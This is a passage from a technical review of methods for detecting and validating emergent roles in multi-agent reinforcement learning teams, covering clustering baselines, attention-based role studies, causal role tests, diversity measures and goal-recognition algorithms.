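Adding the same constant to every squared distance shrinks the numerator and denominator of p by the same factor, so p does not change. Suppose squared distances are 1 within groups and 4 between groups. The distances are then 1 and 2, and the silhouette score is 0.5. Adding 96 makes the squared distances 97 and 100, so the distances are about 9.85 and 10, and the silhouette score falls to about 0.015. The groups are now barely separated, but t-SNE can produce exactly the same plot.

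Bergam and colleagues prove that such an impostor exists for any clustered dataset, and they built one from measurements of 2,638 cells. Plotted in two dimensions, it was nearly impossible to tell from the original. The construction needs at most one dimension fewer than the number of points, so ten agents need at most nine, and ACORM's roles have 64. The impostor keeps the order of each point's neighbors, so a plot may correctly show which agents are most alike while greatly exaggerating how separate the groups are.

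T-SNE can also hide strong clusters, and *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data* (Yang, Chen and Corander, 2021) gives real examples in which better optimization doesn't help. Analysts should therefore compute silhouette scores on the original vectors, not on the plot. ROMA's role plots avoid these problems because Wang and colleagues plotted the roles directly.

### How good the scores look when there are no roles

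Shuffled recordings are only one possible baseline for a clustering score. Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie (2001), in *Estimating the number of clusters in a data set*, built a baseline into their gap statistic, which compares the spread within clusters with the spread expected from reference data. Psychiatric researchers, who have argued for years over whether depression has distinct subtypes, now use a similar check that would carry over directly to trained teams. *Distinct Biotypes of Visual Perception in Major Depressive Disorder* describes two versions:

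1. Generate 1,000 datasets from a single bell-shaped cloud with the same averages and correlations as the real data. Cluster each one and record its silhouette score.
2. Make 1,000 more datasets by shuffling each measurement among the participants, and do the same.

The p-value is the share of scores from data without clusters that exceed the score from the real data. This check can overturn a result that looks fine. In *Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression*, a replication of an earlier study, the best silhouette score was 0.34, with three clusters, but data without clusters scored higher 19% of the time. The original study had reported four clusters without running this test.

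High agreement between repeated clusterings also needs to be compared with a baseline. *Truecluster* gives the example of points scattered evenly over a square. K-means with four clusters tends to divide the points the same way each time because of the square's shape, so agreement is better than chance even though the data contain no clusters. We would want to know what ARI *ExRole*'s procedure gets on shuffled records before treating its ARI as evidence of roles.

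The result depends on which properties of the real data the artificial data preserve. In tests on bell-shaped data without clusters, *The elbow statistic* (2026) found more false clusters when the reference data filled a simple box than when they followed the data's main directions. In a StarCraft recording, remaining health and damage taken are nearly the same measurement. Shuffling them separately destroys that link, so the real data may score better than the shuffled data only because the two features are correlated.

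Correlation over time causes a similar problem. A Marine's position at each step is close to its previous one, so successive records form clumps even if the Marine is wandering aimlessly. Hennig (2015), in *Flexible parametric bootstrap for testing homogeneity against clustering*, recommends artificial data that keep such features, including correlation over time, but leave out anything that would count as a cluster. This advice applies to *ExRole*, where each trajectory supplies about five records with overlapping histories.

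As a comparison for a trained team, the analyst can also record a team without roles, such as one whose agents all follow the same simple script. Any clusters in those recordings come from starting positions and the course of the battle. If the method trains an encoder, the encoder has to be retrained on the role-free data as well, because a loss such as ACORM's contrastive loss could produce tidy clusters even from identical scripts.

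*Beyond subjective and objective in statistics* (2015) explains that failing this check clearly means the data contain no evidence of real clusters, while passing it is only as convincing as the artificial data. *Clustering strategy and method selection* (2015) points out that passing also doesn't validate every cluster. For example, a team could pass because its Medivac is unlike every other agent, even if the division between two groups of Marines is arbitrary.

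### Hong's study of who attends to whom

Hong avoided the matching problem by defining the roles in advance, so each role means the same thing in every training run. Hong then asked whether the relationships between the roles return. The three roles are Strike, which does damage from a distance; Vanguard, which fights in front; and Support. In three-against-three SMACv2 battles, a Marine, a Marauder and a Medivac fill these roles.

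The main network uses attention, in which each agent divides a total weight of 1 between its two teammates. Hong reads these weights as a table of which role attends to which. An additional part of the network, here called the context block, first lets the information about each teammate reflect the other teammates. Hong trained five versions with five seeds each:

| Version | Role labels | Policies | Win rate |
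|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention network | Yes | One per role | 79.4% |
| Attention without the context block | Yes | One per role | 65.6% |
| Plain network | Yes | One per role | 48.0% |
| Attention without labels | No | One shared by all | 65.4% |
| Plain network without labels | No | One per role | 46.4% |

Hong stated four predictions, partly derived from what the roles mean. The attention network should show a pattern at least twice as concentrated as the plain network's. Removing the labels from the attention network should lower performance by more than five percentage points. Vanguard's attention should change most when the team's formation changes, and Strike should attend more to Support than to Vanguard.

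Three of the predictions held. The concentration score was 0.246 for attention and 0.055 for the plain network, removing the labels led to a 14-point drop, and Strike preferred Support in four of five runs. The prediction about formation ended in a near tie between Support and Vanguard, with sensitivities of 0.074 and 0.066, while Strike's was 0.024. An earlier analysis with three seeds had found that Strike preferred Vanguard, which Hong now calls an artifact of the small sample.

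The average weights in the full network are less decisive than the list of successes suggests:

| Attention from | To Strike | To Vanguard | To Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike | – | 0.473 | 0.527 |
| Vanguard | 0.565 | – | 0.435 |
| Support | 0.633 | 0.367 | – |

Strike splits its attention almost evenly. If each run were a coin flip, at least four of five runs would favor Support about 19% of the time. Hong found the same count with nine agents per side, which strengthens the evidence somewhat. On average, Support has the least even split of the three, although Hong expected it to have the most even.

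The concentration score has a more serious problem. It is the standard deviation of all nine cells, including three zeros on the diagonal, which are there because the table covers only attention to teammates. Hong describes the score as zero when attention is uniform, but if every agent split its attention 0.5 to 0.5, the zeros would produce a score of 0.236, barely below the reported 0.246. The other six cells have a standard deviation of only 0.087. Individual runs may be more concentrated than this, because opposite preferences cancel in the average, and Vanguard's and Support's weights did vary by about 0.20 between runs. Any such concentration can't be seen in the published score. Because of the diagonal zeros, the score of 0.252 for a second game, which had three seeds and Vanguard as the favored partner, also means little.

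The two scores also measure different things. The plain network's score comes from gradients, which show how strongly small changes in the input affect the output. Hong therefore added an occlusion check that works on both networks. It blanks out the information about one teammate and measures how much the agent's action probabilities change, using KL divergence. In the full network, the results had a correlation with the attention weights of 0.976 after rescaling each agent's row and 0.655 before. In the plain network with nine agents per side, the teammate whose removal mattered most varied between seeds and didn't depend on role. The occlusion check supports Hong's main claim better than the concentration score does, because it measures an effect on the agent's choices.

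Removing the context block from the architecture reversed Strike's preference. Strike then preferred Vanguard in four of five runs, with average weights of 0.751 for Vanguard and 0.249 for Support. If the block made no difference, the five runs that preferred Support would be split between the two networks at least this unevenly, in this direction, about 10% of the time. The counts alone are weak evidence, but the gap between the average weights is much wider than in the full network. Strike's preference for Support therefore does not follow from the roles or the game alone. Saying that damage dealers need healers would not explain the opposite preference in the network without the block.

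Policies trained with three agents per side won only 22.4% of battles with nine per side, but that was twice the rate of teams trained on the larger battles from the start.

Hong acknowledges that the study covers only three hand-assigned roles and one StarCraft faction, and that attention weights are not causal explanations. The version without labels also shares one policy, so the 14 points are an upper bound on what the labels contribute. Hong does not claim that the learned conventions are optimal, and treats the reversal between three seeds and five as a warning that the measurement itself depends on the seeds.

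### How long a role has to last

Roles can also be unstable within a single battle. Goel and colleagues define an agent's role separately for each time step. In ROMA, a role can pass from one agent to another, and its meaning can change from position to health. If roles switch often enough, the label describes an agent's current situation rather than a role.

Random choice gives a baseline for how long agents stay in a role. If an agent picked one of three roles at random at every step, each spell in a role would last 1.5 steps on average. RODE fixes a role for five steps at a time, so random picks would produce average spells of 7.5 steps. A RODE agent whose spells average seven or eight steps therefore shows no more tendency to stay in a role than chance would produce. When some roles are more common than others, the analyst can estimate the baseline by shuffling the labels among the Marines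 at every step and measuring the spells again.

A label that lasts a long time is not necessarily a role. The most persistent category in ACORM and LDSA is "dead", which no agent ever leaves, and "wounded" lasts because health changes slowly. A better requirement is that a role should outlast the circumstances that triggered it and last at least as long as the job takes. Suppose drawing enemies away takes 20 steps. If a Zealot carries the decoy label only while it is the closest to the enemy, and loses it after three steps, the label only describes its position. If it keeps moving away after another Zealot has come closer, "decoy" begins to describe something about the agent.

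A role can also last longer than any one agent holds it. Two Marines might take turns in front, each for ten steps, so that someone is always there. An analyst who measured only how long each Marine stayed in front would call the role unstable, so it helps to also measure how much of the time somebody fills it.

### When several divisions of labor are equally good

Roles might differ between runs because the task allows several good solutions, in which case the variation is not a fault of the method. In the two-region game studied by Omidshafiei and colleagues, for example, 50 training runs produced three combinations that all earn the same reward. In two of the three, one agent goes to A and the other to B. These two are the same division of labor with the agents swapped, so an analyst who matches roles instead of agents would count two divisions in total instead of three.

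In such a task, the *set* of solutions should recur, and finding it takes many runs. If three solutions are equally likely, five runs will miss at least one of them 38% of the time. A solution that appears in one run out of ten will be absent from all five runs 59% of the time. Studies in this field commonly use five seeds, which can be enough to show that roles vary but is too few to list the alternatives.

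The roles observed also depend on when training stops. In one of the 50 runs, the team switched back and forth between two combinations throughout training, with one agent settled on a region while its partner kept changing. Two copies saved at different times in that run could suggest different divisions of labor.

The reply also needs evidence that the method isn't causing the variation. An analyst can cluster each team's recordings several times, then compare different teams. If two clusterings of the same team disagree as much as the clusterings of two different teams, the differences between teams aren't evidence about the task. The different solutions should also earn similar rewards. Hong's two attention networks don't meet that condition, because the win rate was 14 points lower for the one in which Strike preferred Vanguard. The missing context block could explain both the preference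 and the lower win rate.

Two solutions that earn similar rewards may still perform differently on another map. For example, on a map with no room to run, a team that relies on a decoy may do worse than one that fights in a line. An analyst who trained 20 teams could report that 12 used a decoy, eight did not, and both groups won equally often. Those results would support the claim that each of the 12 teams uses a decoy, but not that the map requires one.

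## Testing whether roles explain what the team does

On MMM2, the "medic" role appears in every training run and lasts the whole battle, but it only restates the Medivac's unit type. An analyst who finds a stable role therefore still needs to check three things. First, the role should predict what agents do better than their unit type, their position and the time step already do. Second, swapping or removing the role should change behavior. Third, if the role explains why the team wins, a team without it should do worse.

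### What a role adds to unit type

Suppose an analyst sorts the Marauders and Marines from 20 battles on MMM2 into two roles, A and B, using the first part of each battle. The analyst then counts how many of them advance during the next five steps. In this invented example, the counts are:

| | Role A | Role B |
|---|---|---|
| Marauders | 24 of 30 (80%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| Marines | 8 of 40 (20%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
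| Both types | 32 of 70 (46%) | 28 of 110 (25%) |

Agents in role A advance almost twice as often overall (bottom row) because role A contains most of the Marauders. Marauders advance 80% of the time in either role, and Marines 20%, so once we know an agent's type, knowing its role doesn't improve the prediction. An analyst who looked only at the bottom row might call the agents in role A "attackers".

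In a second invented example, the groups are the same size and each unit type advances as often overall as before:

| | Role A | Role B |
|---|---|---|
| Marauders | 27 of 30 (90%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| Marines | 20 of 40 (50%) | 8 of 100 (8%) |
| Both types | 47 of 70 (67%) | 13 of 110 (12%) |

Here the role makes a difference within each unit type. If we know only the unit type, our uncertainty about whether an agent will advance is 0.72 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Also knowing the role doesn't change this uncertainty in the first example, but lowers it by about a fifth, to 0.58 bits, in the second.

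The role in the second example could still be a proxy for something simpler. If role A contains the Marines that started nearest the enemy, their position may predict the next move just as well. To check, the analyst can fit one model that predicts each action from unit type, position, health and time step, and another that also uses the role. The two should be compared on whole battles not used to fit either model, because steps from the same battle are too similar for a fair test.

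ROMA's roles have little chance of passing this check. The role encoder's only input is the current observation, so apart from the random draw, a role can only condense information already in that observation. The simpler model already has the position and health that Wang and colleagues found in the roles.

### Agents that see only the clock

The comparison should include the time step because Ellis and colleagues found that agents given only an identity number and the time step learned good policies on 10 of 14 SMAC maps. The exceptions were corridor, 6h_vs_8z, 3s5z_vs_3s6z and 5m_vs_6m. (Names such as 6h_vs_8z list the units on each side, here six Hydralisks against eight Zealots.) On four other maps, these clock-only agents, when trained with MAPPO, a standard method with no role mechanism, did as well as agents that could see. On maps such as 27m_vs_30m, they did much worse than agents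 that could see but still won often.

The MAPPO versions of the clock-only agents still had some indirect information about positions, because they had the game's list of currently possible actions, which leaves out attacks on enemies beyond firing range.

Ellis and colleagues also trained a network to reproduce QMIX's estimate of how well the team would do, with every feature of the battle hidden from the network. For most of a battle, the error was 5% to 10% of the average estimate, and it peaked at about 15%. This is weaker evidence about roles than the results from the clock-only agents, because a team's prospects can be predictable even when its members' actions are not.

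Battles on the original maps unfold so similarly that identity, position, health and time step tend to vary together. An analyst may report that a certain Marine withdraws when it is badly hurt, but it may actually withdraw at step 12, which is about when it is usually badly hurt. Both descriptions fit every recording, and the analyst could tell them apart only if something unusual happened, such as the Marine reaching step 12 unharmed.

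An analyst who infers roles from these maps therefore needs a further test before making claims such as "withdraws when wounded". The analyst could start the Marine at a different level of health, or move to SMACv2, which randomizes units and starting positions. Clock-only agents learned no good policy on any SMACv2 map. Hiding every feature from the estimating network added an error of at least 12% of the average estimate on the SMACv2 maps tested, compared with at most 7% on the original maps.

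### Swapping and removing roles

A role may predict an agent's next move only because both depend on the same situation. To test whether a role embedding affects behavior, an experimenter can overwrite the front Marine's embedding with a teammate's for several steps and leave its observations alone. As a control, the experimenter can overwrite it with an embedding that is equally far from the original but that no agent uses. The result supports an effect of the role only if the teammate's embedding makes the Marine act like that teammate, not just differently than before.

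Removing a role is harder, because taking the front Marine out of the battle also leaves the team with one fewer gun. A fair test compares this with removing a different Marine. If another Marine takes the removed one's place at the front, the win rate may hardly change even though the team needs somebody there, so the experimenter should also record who takes over.

Published studies rarely go this far. In RODE's ablation, random action sets did no better than QMIX, but Wang and colleagues trained those teams from scratch rather than altering a finished one. ExRole's swaps altered finished teams and showed that behavior followed the written instruction.

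*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger evidence, from language-model agents, that one member's role can change what a whole team achieves. In the study, a project manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model, built a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average, which is impossible on this data, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

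In the basic team, each coder worked on one module. These teams' programs caught fewer cases than a single agent's programs did. The experimenters then tried various changes, including having the manager appoint one coder as safety lead, with responsibility for the whole system and permission to edit any file. They ran each setup about 30 times with each of five models.

To find out why some changes worked, they had another model read the transcripts. It noted whether any agent tested the complete program, discovered that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. The table shows how many more sepsis cases each setup caught than the basic team, in percentage points, and how much of that gain remains after a regression accounts for these three behaviors.

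| Setup | Gain over the basic team | Gain that remains |
|---|---|---|
| One agent working alone | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a written safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

Testing, discovering and fixing account for 76% of the gain from appointing a lead, so the lead's title fits what the teams did differently. They account for only 6% of the gain from the document, which Srinivasan and colleagues think made coders more cautious within their own modules. Telling all eight coders that they were personally responsible for safety did not close the gap, so the benefit came from giving one agent the job and not just from mentioning safety.

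The 76% is less certain than the overall gain. Nobody randomly assigned testing to some runs and not others, and the model that annotated the transcripts had access to each run's final result, which could have biased its judgments. The lead's effect was also uneven on two of the five models. In a second task, building a news recommender, appointing a lead alone helped inconsistently, and the three behaviors consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

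As with ExRole, the experimenters wrote this role themselves. Their study shows that a role can change how a team behaves, but a cluster that an analyst finds in recordings would need its own test.

### Can a team without a role mechanism do as well?

Wang and colleagues concluded from ROMA's training on MMM2 that specialization was indispensable to the team's improvement. Both ROMA and RODE beat QMIX in their original tests, but those comparisons did not show how well QMIX would do with better settings.

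Hu, Harding and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, retuned QMIX without adding anything resembling a role. They changed the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the network's weights. They added eligibility traces, which let training use rewards from several steps ahead and rely less on the network's own early estimates. They also adjusted how long agents keep trying random actions, along with the size of the network and other settings. The win rates on the five hardest maps were:

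| Map | QMIX before | Tuned for each map | Nearly the same settings on all maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| corridor | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 6h_vs_8z | 0% | 93% | 84% |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 3% | 93% | 75% |
| 27m_vs_30m | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| MMM2 | 98% | 100% | 100% |

The middle column overstates QMIX's performance because it gives the best result after separate tuning on each map. The last column is a fairer measure and still shows a very large improvement. Three of these maps (corridor, 6h_vs_8z and 3s5z_vs_3s6z) are among the four where clock-only agents failed, so retuned QMIX succeeded where replaying a memorized sequence isn't enough.

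On MMM2, QMIX won 98% of battles even before the map-by-map tuning, so a team can win there without ROMA's role mechanism. That doesn't show that a team can win without division of labor, which may still be "indispensable". QMIX's Medivac has a different job from its Marines, and two Marines running the same network may settle into different jobs because they have different identity numbers and see different things.

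The retest compared QMIX with eight other methods, but ROMA and RODE were not among them. The same tuning might have improved them too.

Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, include RODE in their comparison, using figures from the RODE paper. On MMM2, MAPPO won 90.6% of battles, RODE 89.8% and QMIX 87.5%. But MAPPO and QMIX could train for up to ten million steps, and after only as many steps as RODE, MAPPO won 51.6% with one version of its inputs and 28.1% with another. On corridor, MAPPO did better than RODE after equal training, winning 93.8% of battles to RODE's 65.6%.

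RODE's roles thus seem to have greatly reduced the training needed on MMM2 without making the final team better. This fits Wang and colleagues' view that the action sets help mainly with exploration. Exploration can also improve without roles. Hu and colleagues reported a 38% gain on 6h_vs_8z after extending QMIX's period of random actions from 100,000 steps to 500,000.

Someone has to examine recordings of the role-free winners to find out whether they divide their work, and corridor would be a good map to start with. Ellis and colleagues write that it requires the six Zealots to block a narrow passage so that the Zerglings can't surround them. The RODE and LDSA teams described earlier used decoys instead. If retuned QMIX teams also send out decoys, the tactic probably owes more to the map than to role learning. If they win by holding the passage, the decoy role explains how some teams win,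 but the map doesn't require it.

### Measuring differences without naming roles

An analyst can also measure how much the members of a team differ without sorting them into roles. Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2023), in *System Neural Diversity*, do this by giving two agents' policies the same observation and comparing the actions they would choose:

d(i,j) = average over observations o of W( π_i(o), π_j(o) )

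SND = average of d(i,j) over all pairs of agents

π_i(o) is the distribution from which agent i would draw its action. W is the Wasserstein distance, the least effort needed to reshape one distribution into the other. For two bell curves of equal width, it is the distance between their means. KL divergence would grow without limit as the policies became more certain of their actions, whereas this distance stays finite.

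In one test, simulated robots had to drive to assigned goals. Four robots with four different goals had a high System Neural Diversity (SND), and four robots with the same goal had an SND close to zero, although both teams reached the same reward. However, SND can change while the number of roles stays the same, because it averages the differences between pairs of robots. With two goals and one robot per goal, it was 1.49. With two robots per goal, four of the six pairs have different goals, so we would expect 4/6 of 1.49, or 0.99, and the measured value was 0.98. With four robots per goal, a larger share of the pairs had the same goal, and SND was 0.81.

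A second test shows that teams can earn equal rewards and still behave differently. Two identical robots carried a rod with an off-center weight through a gap. Teams with separate policies and teams with one shared policy both learned to do this perfectly, but the teams with separate policies had a much higher SND. They also performed better when Bettini and colleagues added noise to the observations.

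The robots with the shared policy also behaved differently from each other, because each could infer from its motion which end of the rod it was carrying. SND measures differences between policies, so two copies of one policy always have an SND of zero, even when the agents behave differently. StarCraft teams often share one network, so if the identity number counts as part of the observation, their SND is zero however well they divide the work.

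Hu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Diagnosis via Measuring Role Diversity in Cooperative Multi-agent RL*, a different group from the one that retuned QMIX, measure what agents do during a battle. They use three measures of what they call role diversity:

- The action-based measure compares how often two agents take each action over a stretch of time, using KL divergence in both directions. Two footballers passing back and forth do opposite things at any moment but look alike over a minute.
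- The trajectory-based measure uses the overlap between the areas that two agents can see. Less overlap means more diversity.
- The contribution-based measure compares the values that the agents' networks assign to their own situations.

The action-based results bear on the unit-type confound because they show that unit type is a poor guide to how differently agents will behave. When every action counts separately, four identical Marines scored 12.1 against three Zealots and 19.3 against four, while a team of four different unit types scored 22.5 against five Zealots. Adding one enemy thus closed most of the gap between the Marines' score and the mixed team's. Hu, Xie and colleagues also warn that it is hard to define roles before finding a good policy.

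The measure also helped predict whether agents should share a network. Against three Zealots, sharing made almost no difference to the Marines' final reward. Against four, the Marines improved by 8.4 points with a shared network, 12.7 with separate networks, and 14.7 with partial sharing.

The contribution-based measure is harder to trust because its values come from QMIX's simpler predecessor, in which one agent's score means little by itself. A large difference between two scores may be weak evidence of which agent contributed more.

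### Shuffled baselines for groups of language models

Differences between agents are useful only if they complement each other. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) tested for this in groups of ten agents that could not communicate. In each round, every agent guessed a number from 0 to 50, and the guesses had to add up to a hidden target. The agents then learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all respond to "too high" by lowering their guesses in the same way, the total tends to swing above and below the target, so some agents need to adjust differently from others.

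Riedl's tests look for synergy, which is information that agents provide jointly but not separately. Suppose two agents each guess high or low at random, and the next total is wrong exactly when their guesses match. One guess alone doesn't help to predict the next total, but the two together determine it. One of the tests compares how well the group's error V predicts its own next value with how well the individual guesses X_k predict it:

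S = I(V_t ; V_t+1) − Σ_k I(X_k,t ; V_t+1)

A positive score means the group's error carries information about the next round that the separate guesses don't. With so few rounds, chance can also produce a positive score, so Riedl compared it with scores from shuffled data. One shuffle swaps guesses among the agents within each round, which keeps the group's total but destroys any lasting individual habits. Another shifts the agents' guesses in time, so each agent keeps its habits but no longer lines up with the others.

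Riedl ran 200 groups under each of three prompts, using GPT-4.1. The plain prompt explained the game. The second also gave each agent a persona, such as an engineer who likes classical music. The third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

On the test above, only about 3.5% of groups had a p-value below 0.05. Chance alone should produce about 5%, so the combined p-value for all groups, below 10⁻¹⁶, is hard to trust. Results were clearer on a second test, which measures whether two agents' guesses jointly predict their next guesses. On that test, synergy was significant in 37% of groups with the plain prompt, 44% with personas and 18% with the instruction to think about others.

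The ranking depends on the baseline, though. When Riedl divided the guesses more finely and subtracted what agents would do if each searched by halving the range, only the groups told to think about others still showed synergy. When Riedl kept the finer division but removed only a time trend, those groups failed the test and the others passed.

A simpler test checks for lasting habits in each agent. Riedl predicted the guesses from the round alone, then added a separate average for each agent, and then a separate trend for each. This is the same kind of comparison as adding role as a predictor alongside unit type and time step. Personas made lasting differences between agents more common, and the instruction to think about others made them more common still.

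Yet the three prompts did not differ significantly in how often groups found the target. Riedl found that synergy was associated with success when the agents also shared overlapping information about the goal. The third prompt may have helped indirectly by raising synergy, but this effect narrowly missed significance (p = 0.053). These findings come from one game, although results were broadly similar with three other capable models.

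The third prompt also told agents to consider what roles others might be playing, such as guessing higher or lower, and asked them to complement the group. If an analyst found "high guessers" and "low guessers" in those recordings, these roles would partly reflect the prompt.

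## Inferring a team's goals from its actions

The observer who says that the front Marine is protecting the second one is attributing a goal to the front Marine, as well as a role. Goal recognition is the study of how to infer such goals from behavior. A program called a recognizer takes a list of candidate goals and a record of an agent's actions, and ranks the goals by how well each explains the actions.

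### From planners to learned policies

One influential approach relies on planners, which are programs that search for the cheapest sequence of actions that reaches a given goal. For Ramírez and Geffner (2009), in *Plan Recognition as Planning*, a goal explains the observed actions only if some optimal plan for it includes them, so a single wasteful step can rule out every goal. A year later, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, they compared costs instead. For each goal G, the planner finds the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions O and the cheapest plan that doesn't. The odds of seeing O under that goal are then

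P(O | G) / P(not O | G) = exp( −β [ c(G, O) − c(G, not O) ] )

where c is the cost of each plan and β sets how much costs matter. In their example, an agent crosses a grid toward one of six goals. After six steps, the cheapest route to goal A that includes the agent's path costs 3.17 more than the cheapest route that doesn't. For goal C the difference is 0.83. With β at 1, the path therefore has a probability of 0.04 under A and 0.30 under C. The agent was actually taking an indirect route to E, which became the clear favorite only after step 11.

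This approach needs a precise description of what every action does, and it has to run the planner during recognition. Amado, Mirsky and Meneguzzi (2022), in *Goal Recognition as Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the planner with learning. Their method, GRAQL, builds a separate table of values for each candidate goal g. The entry Q_g(s, a) estimates the future reward for taking action a in state s if the only reward comes from reaching g. The simplest of their three scores adds up the values of the observed actions, and the goal with the highest total wins:

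MaxUtil(g) = Σ_i Q_g(s_i, a_i)

The second score turns each table into action probabilities and compares them with the observed actions using a modified KL divergence. The third uses the first observed action with a probability of 0.1 or less under the goal. The later that action comes, the better the goal fits.

Amado and colleagues tested GRAQL on 210 problems from two block-and-disk puzzles and a grid world, with four candidate goals in each problem. When the recognizer received every action and the agent made no detours, it picked the right goal every time using the KL score. With only a tenth of the actions, it was right in eight or nine problems out of ten. The published accuracy figures for that condition are higher, at 0.90 to 0.95, because they also count every wrong goal that the recognizer rejected. By that measure, choosing one of the four goals at random would score 0.625.

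Ramírez and Geffner's recognizer, by contrast, nearly always had the true goal among its top choices after seeing a tenth of the actions in the same problems, but it often tied that goal with others. Amado and colleagues count these ties against it, which makes sense if the recognizer has to choose one goal. For someone writing an explanation, a tie can be more useful, because a few actions may fit several goals equally well.

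Their noise test shows that the choice of score matters too. They inserted two pointless actions into each sequence, followed by the actions needed to get back on course, and gave the recognizer half of the resulting sequence. In the blocks puzzle, the KL score dropped from ten out of ten correct to five, while MaxUtil still got nine.

### DRACO: policy networks and continuous movement

A table needs an entry for every state, so GRAQL can handle a robot arm only if someone divides the arm's positions into small cells. Nageris, Meneguzzi and Mirsky (2025), in *Goal Recognition using Actor-Critic Optimization*, avoid this by training a policy network for each goal, with a reward for being close to it. Their method, DRACO, measures how far each observed action lies from what the policy would do. One version uses the difference between the observed action and an action drawn from the policy,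 a simplified Wasserstein distance. The other uses a Z-score, which divides the distance from the policy's average action μ by the policy's spread σ:

Δ(g) = average over steps of | a_i − μ_g(s_i) | / σ_g(s_i)

If all goals are equally likely beforehand, DRACO then converts the distances into probabilities:

P(g | O) = exp(−Δ(g)) / Σ_g′ exp(−Δ(g′))

If the arm's movements average one standard deviation from the policy for the left target and four from the policy for the right target, the left target gets a probability of 95%.

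In tests with a simulated robot arm, DRACO was usually at least as accurate as GRAQL. It needed 8 MB of memory, compared with about 3,200 MB for GRAQL. It also trained in about 14 minutes instead of 18 hours, partly because only DRACO ran on a graphics processor. In simple mazes, DRACO, GRAQL and the planner-based recognizer all identified every goal correctly once they were given at least half of each path.

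Nageris and colleagues also compared the recognizers' confidence, which they define as the gap between the two highest probabilities divided by the highest. In the mazes it averaged 71% for DRACO, 9% for GRAQL and 13% for the planner. They count high confidence as an advantage, but their results for a maze with lava give a reason not to treat it as the chance of being right. DRACO picked the right goal in six of ten problems with 10% of the path and in nine of ten with 30%, but its average confidence fell from 81% to 64%.

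In a maze with two goals, the planner rated both goals equally after 10% of the path, while DRACO chose correctly every time with 77% confidence. Yet Nageris and colleagues note that the goals can be impossible to tell apart from so little of a path. DRACO may have succeeded because its policies share habits with the observed agents, such as which way they turn first. But DRACO also used images, which the planner didn't have, so the comparison can't show whether shared habits are the reason. If they are, DRACO would lose its advantage with agents that have other habits.

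### GRAIL: learning how the actor really behaves

*GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) addresses this dependence on habits. In its example, a person can walk to the grocery store by going north and then east, or east and then north. Both routes take the same time, but this person always goes north first to walk through a park. If the person sets off east, a recognizer that expects any shortest path will rate the store and the office, which lies to the southeast, as equally likely destinations, while someone who knew this habit would guess the office.

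GRAIL learns one policy per goal by imitating demonstrations, so the policy absorbs the actor's detours and preferences. It scores a goal by the negative average squared difference between the policy's actions and the observed ones:

S(g) = −(1/T) Σ_t ‖ π_g(s_t) − a_t ‖²

The method selects the goal whose score is closest to zero. Elhadad and colleagues tried three ways of learning the policies. The simplest, behavioral cloning, treats each demonstrated action as the correct answer for its state. The other two, GAIL and AIRL, train the policy against a second network, which is trained to distinguish the policy's behavior from the demonstrations.

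They turned the park example into a grid task with two goals and let the recognizers see the first 20% to 40% of each path. All three versions of GRAIL had a perfect F1 score, a measure that combines missed goals and false alarms. GRAQL scored between 0.3 and 0.5. The advantage was smaller for actors that wasted moves by turning around before each action, and mixed for actors that took the shortest path:

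| Actor | Candidate goals | GRAQL | GRAIL, cloning | GRAIL, GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wastes moves | 2 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Wastes moves | 6 | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Shortest path | 2 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Shortest path | 6 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.92 |

These are F1 scores after 30% of the path. Imitation clearly helps when the actor has consistent quirks. Without such quirks, GRAQL does at least as well as imitation when there are few goals.

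GRAIL is hard to use for explaining a trained team because it needs demonstrations of the actor pursuing each goal, labeled with that goal. To use it on the front Marine, an analyst would need recordings in which the Marine is known to be protecting a teammate, which is what the analyst is trying to find out. GRAQL and DRACO don't need labeled recordings, but they need a reward for each goal, and in both methods a goal is a state to reach. A reward for standing at a given point is easy to write, but "protect the second Marine" could mean staying between it and the enemy, drawing fire or killing whatever attacks it, and each version would produce a different policy to compare with the Marine's behavior.

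### When the true goal is not on the list

Suppose an analyst settles on two candidate goals for the front Marine, A ("protect the second Marine") and B ("retreat"), and has a policy for each. The recording contains three actions. The invented probabilities below also include a third goal, C ("get into firing range"), which the analyst left out:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
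| A: protect | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| B: retreat | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.024 |
| C: get into range (not on the list) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.729 |

If A and B are equally likely beforehand, the probability of A is 0.21 / (0.21 + 0.024), or about 90%. Suppose the Marine was actually getting into range. The recognizer would still give "protect" a probability of 90%, because the calculation doesn't use C's row. If C were included, the probabilities would be 76% for C, 22% for A and 2% for B.

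The 90% therefore only compares A with B and doesn't measure how well A fits. If every probability in the first two rows were ten times smaller, both goals would be terrible explanations, but A would still get 90%. DRACO's formula has the same property, since average distances of 11 and 14 produce the same 95% as distances of 1 and 4.

An analyst can catch terrible explanations by reporting the products as well as the percentages, and by adding an actor that moves at random. With four possible actions, random moves would give three actions a probability of 0.25³, or about 0.016. That is higher than the product for either goal in the version with the smaller probabilities, so neither goal is worth reporting. These checks would not help in the original example, where A fits fairly well but is still wrong, which an analyst could discover only by thinking of C.

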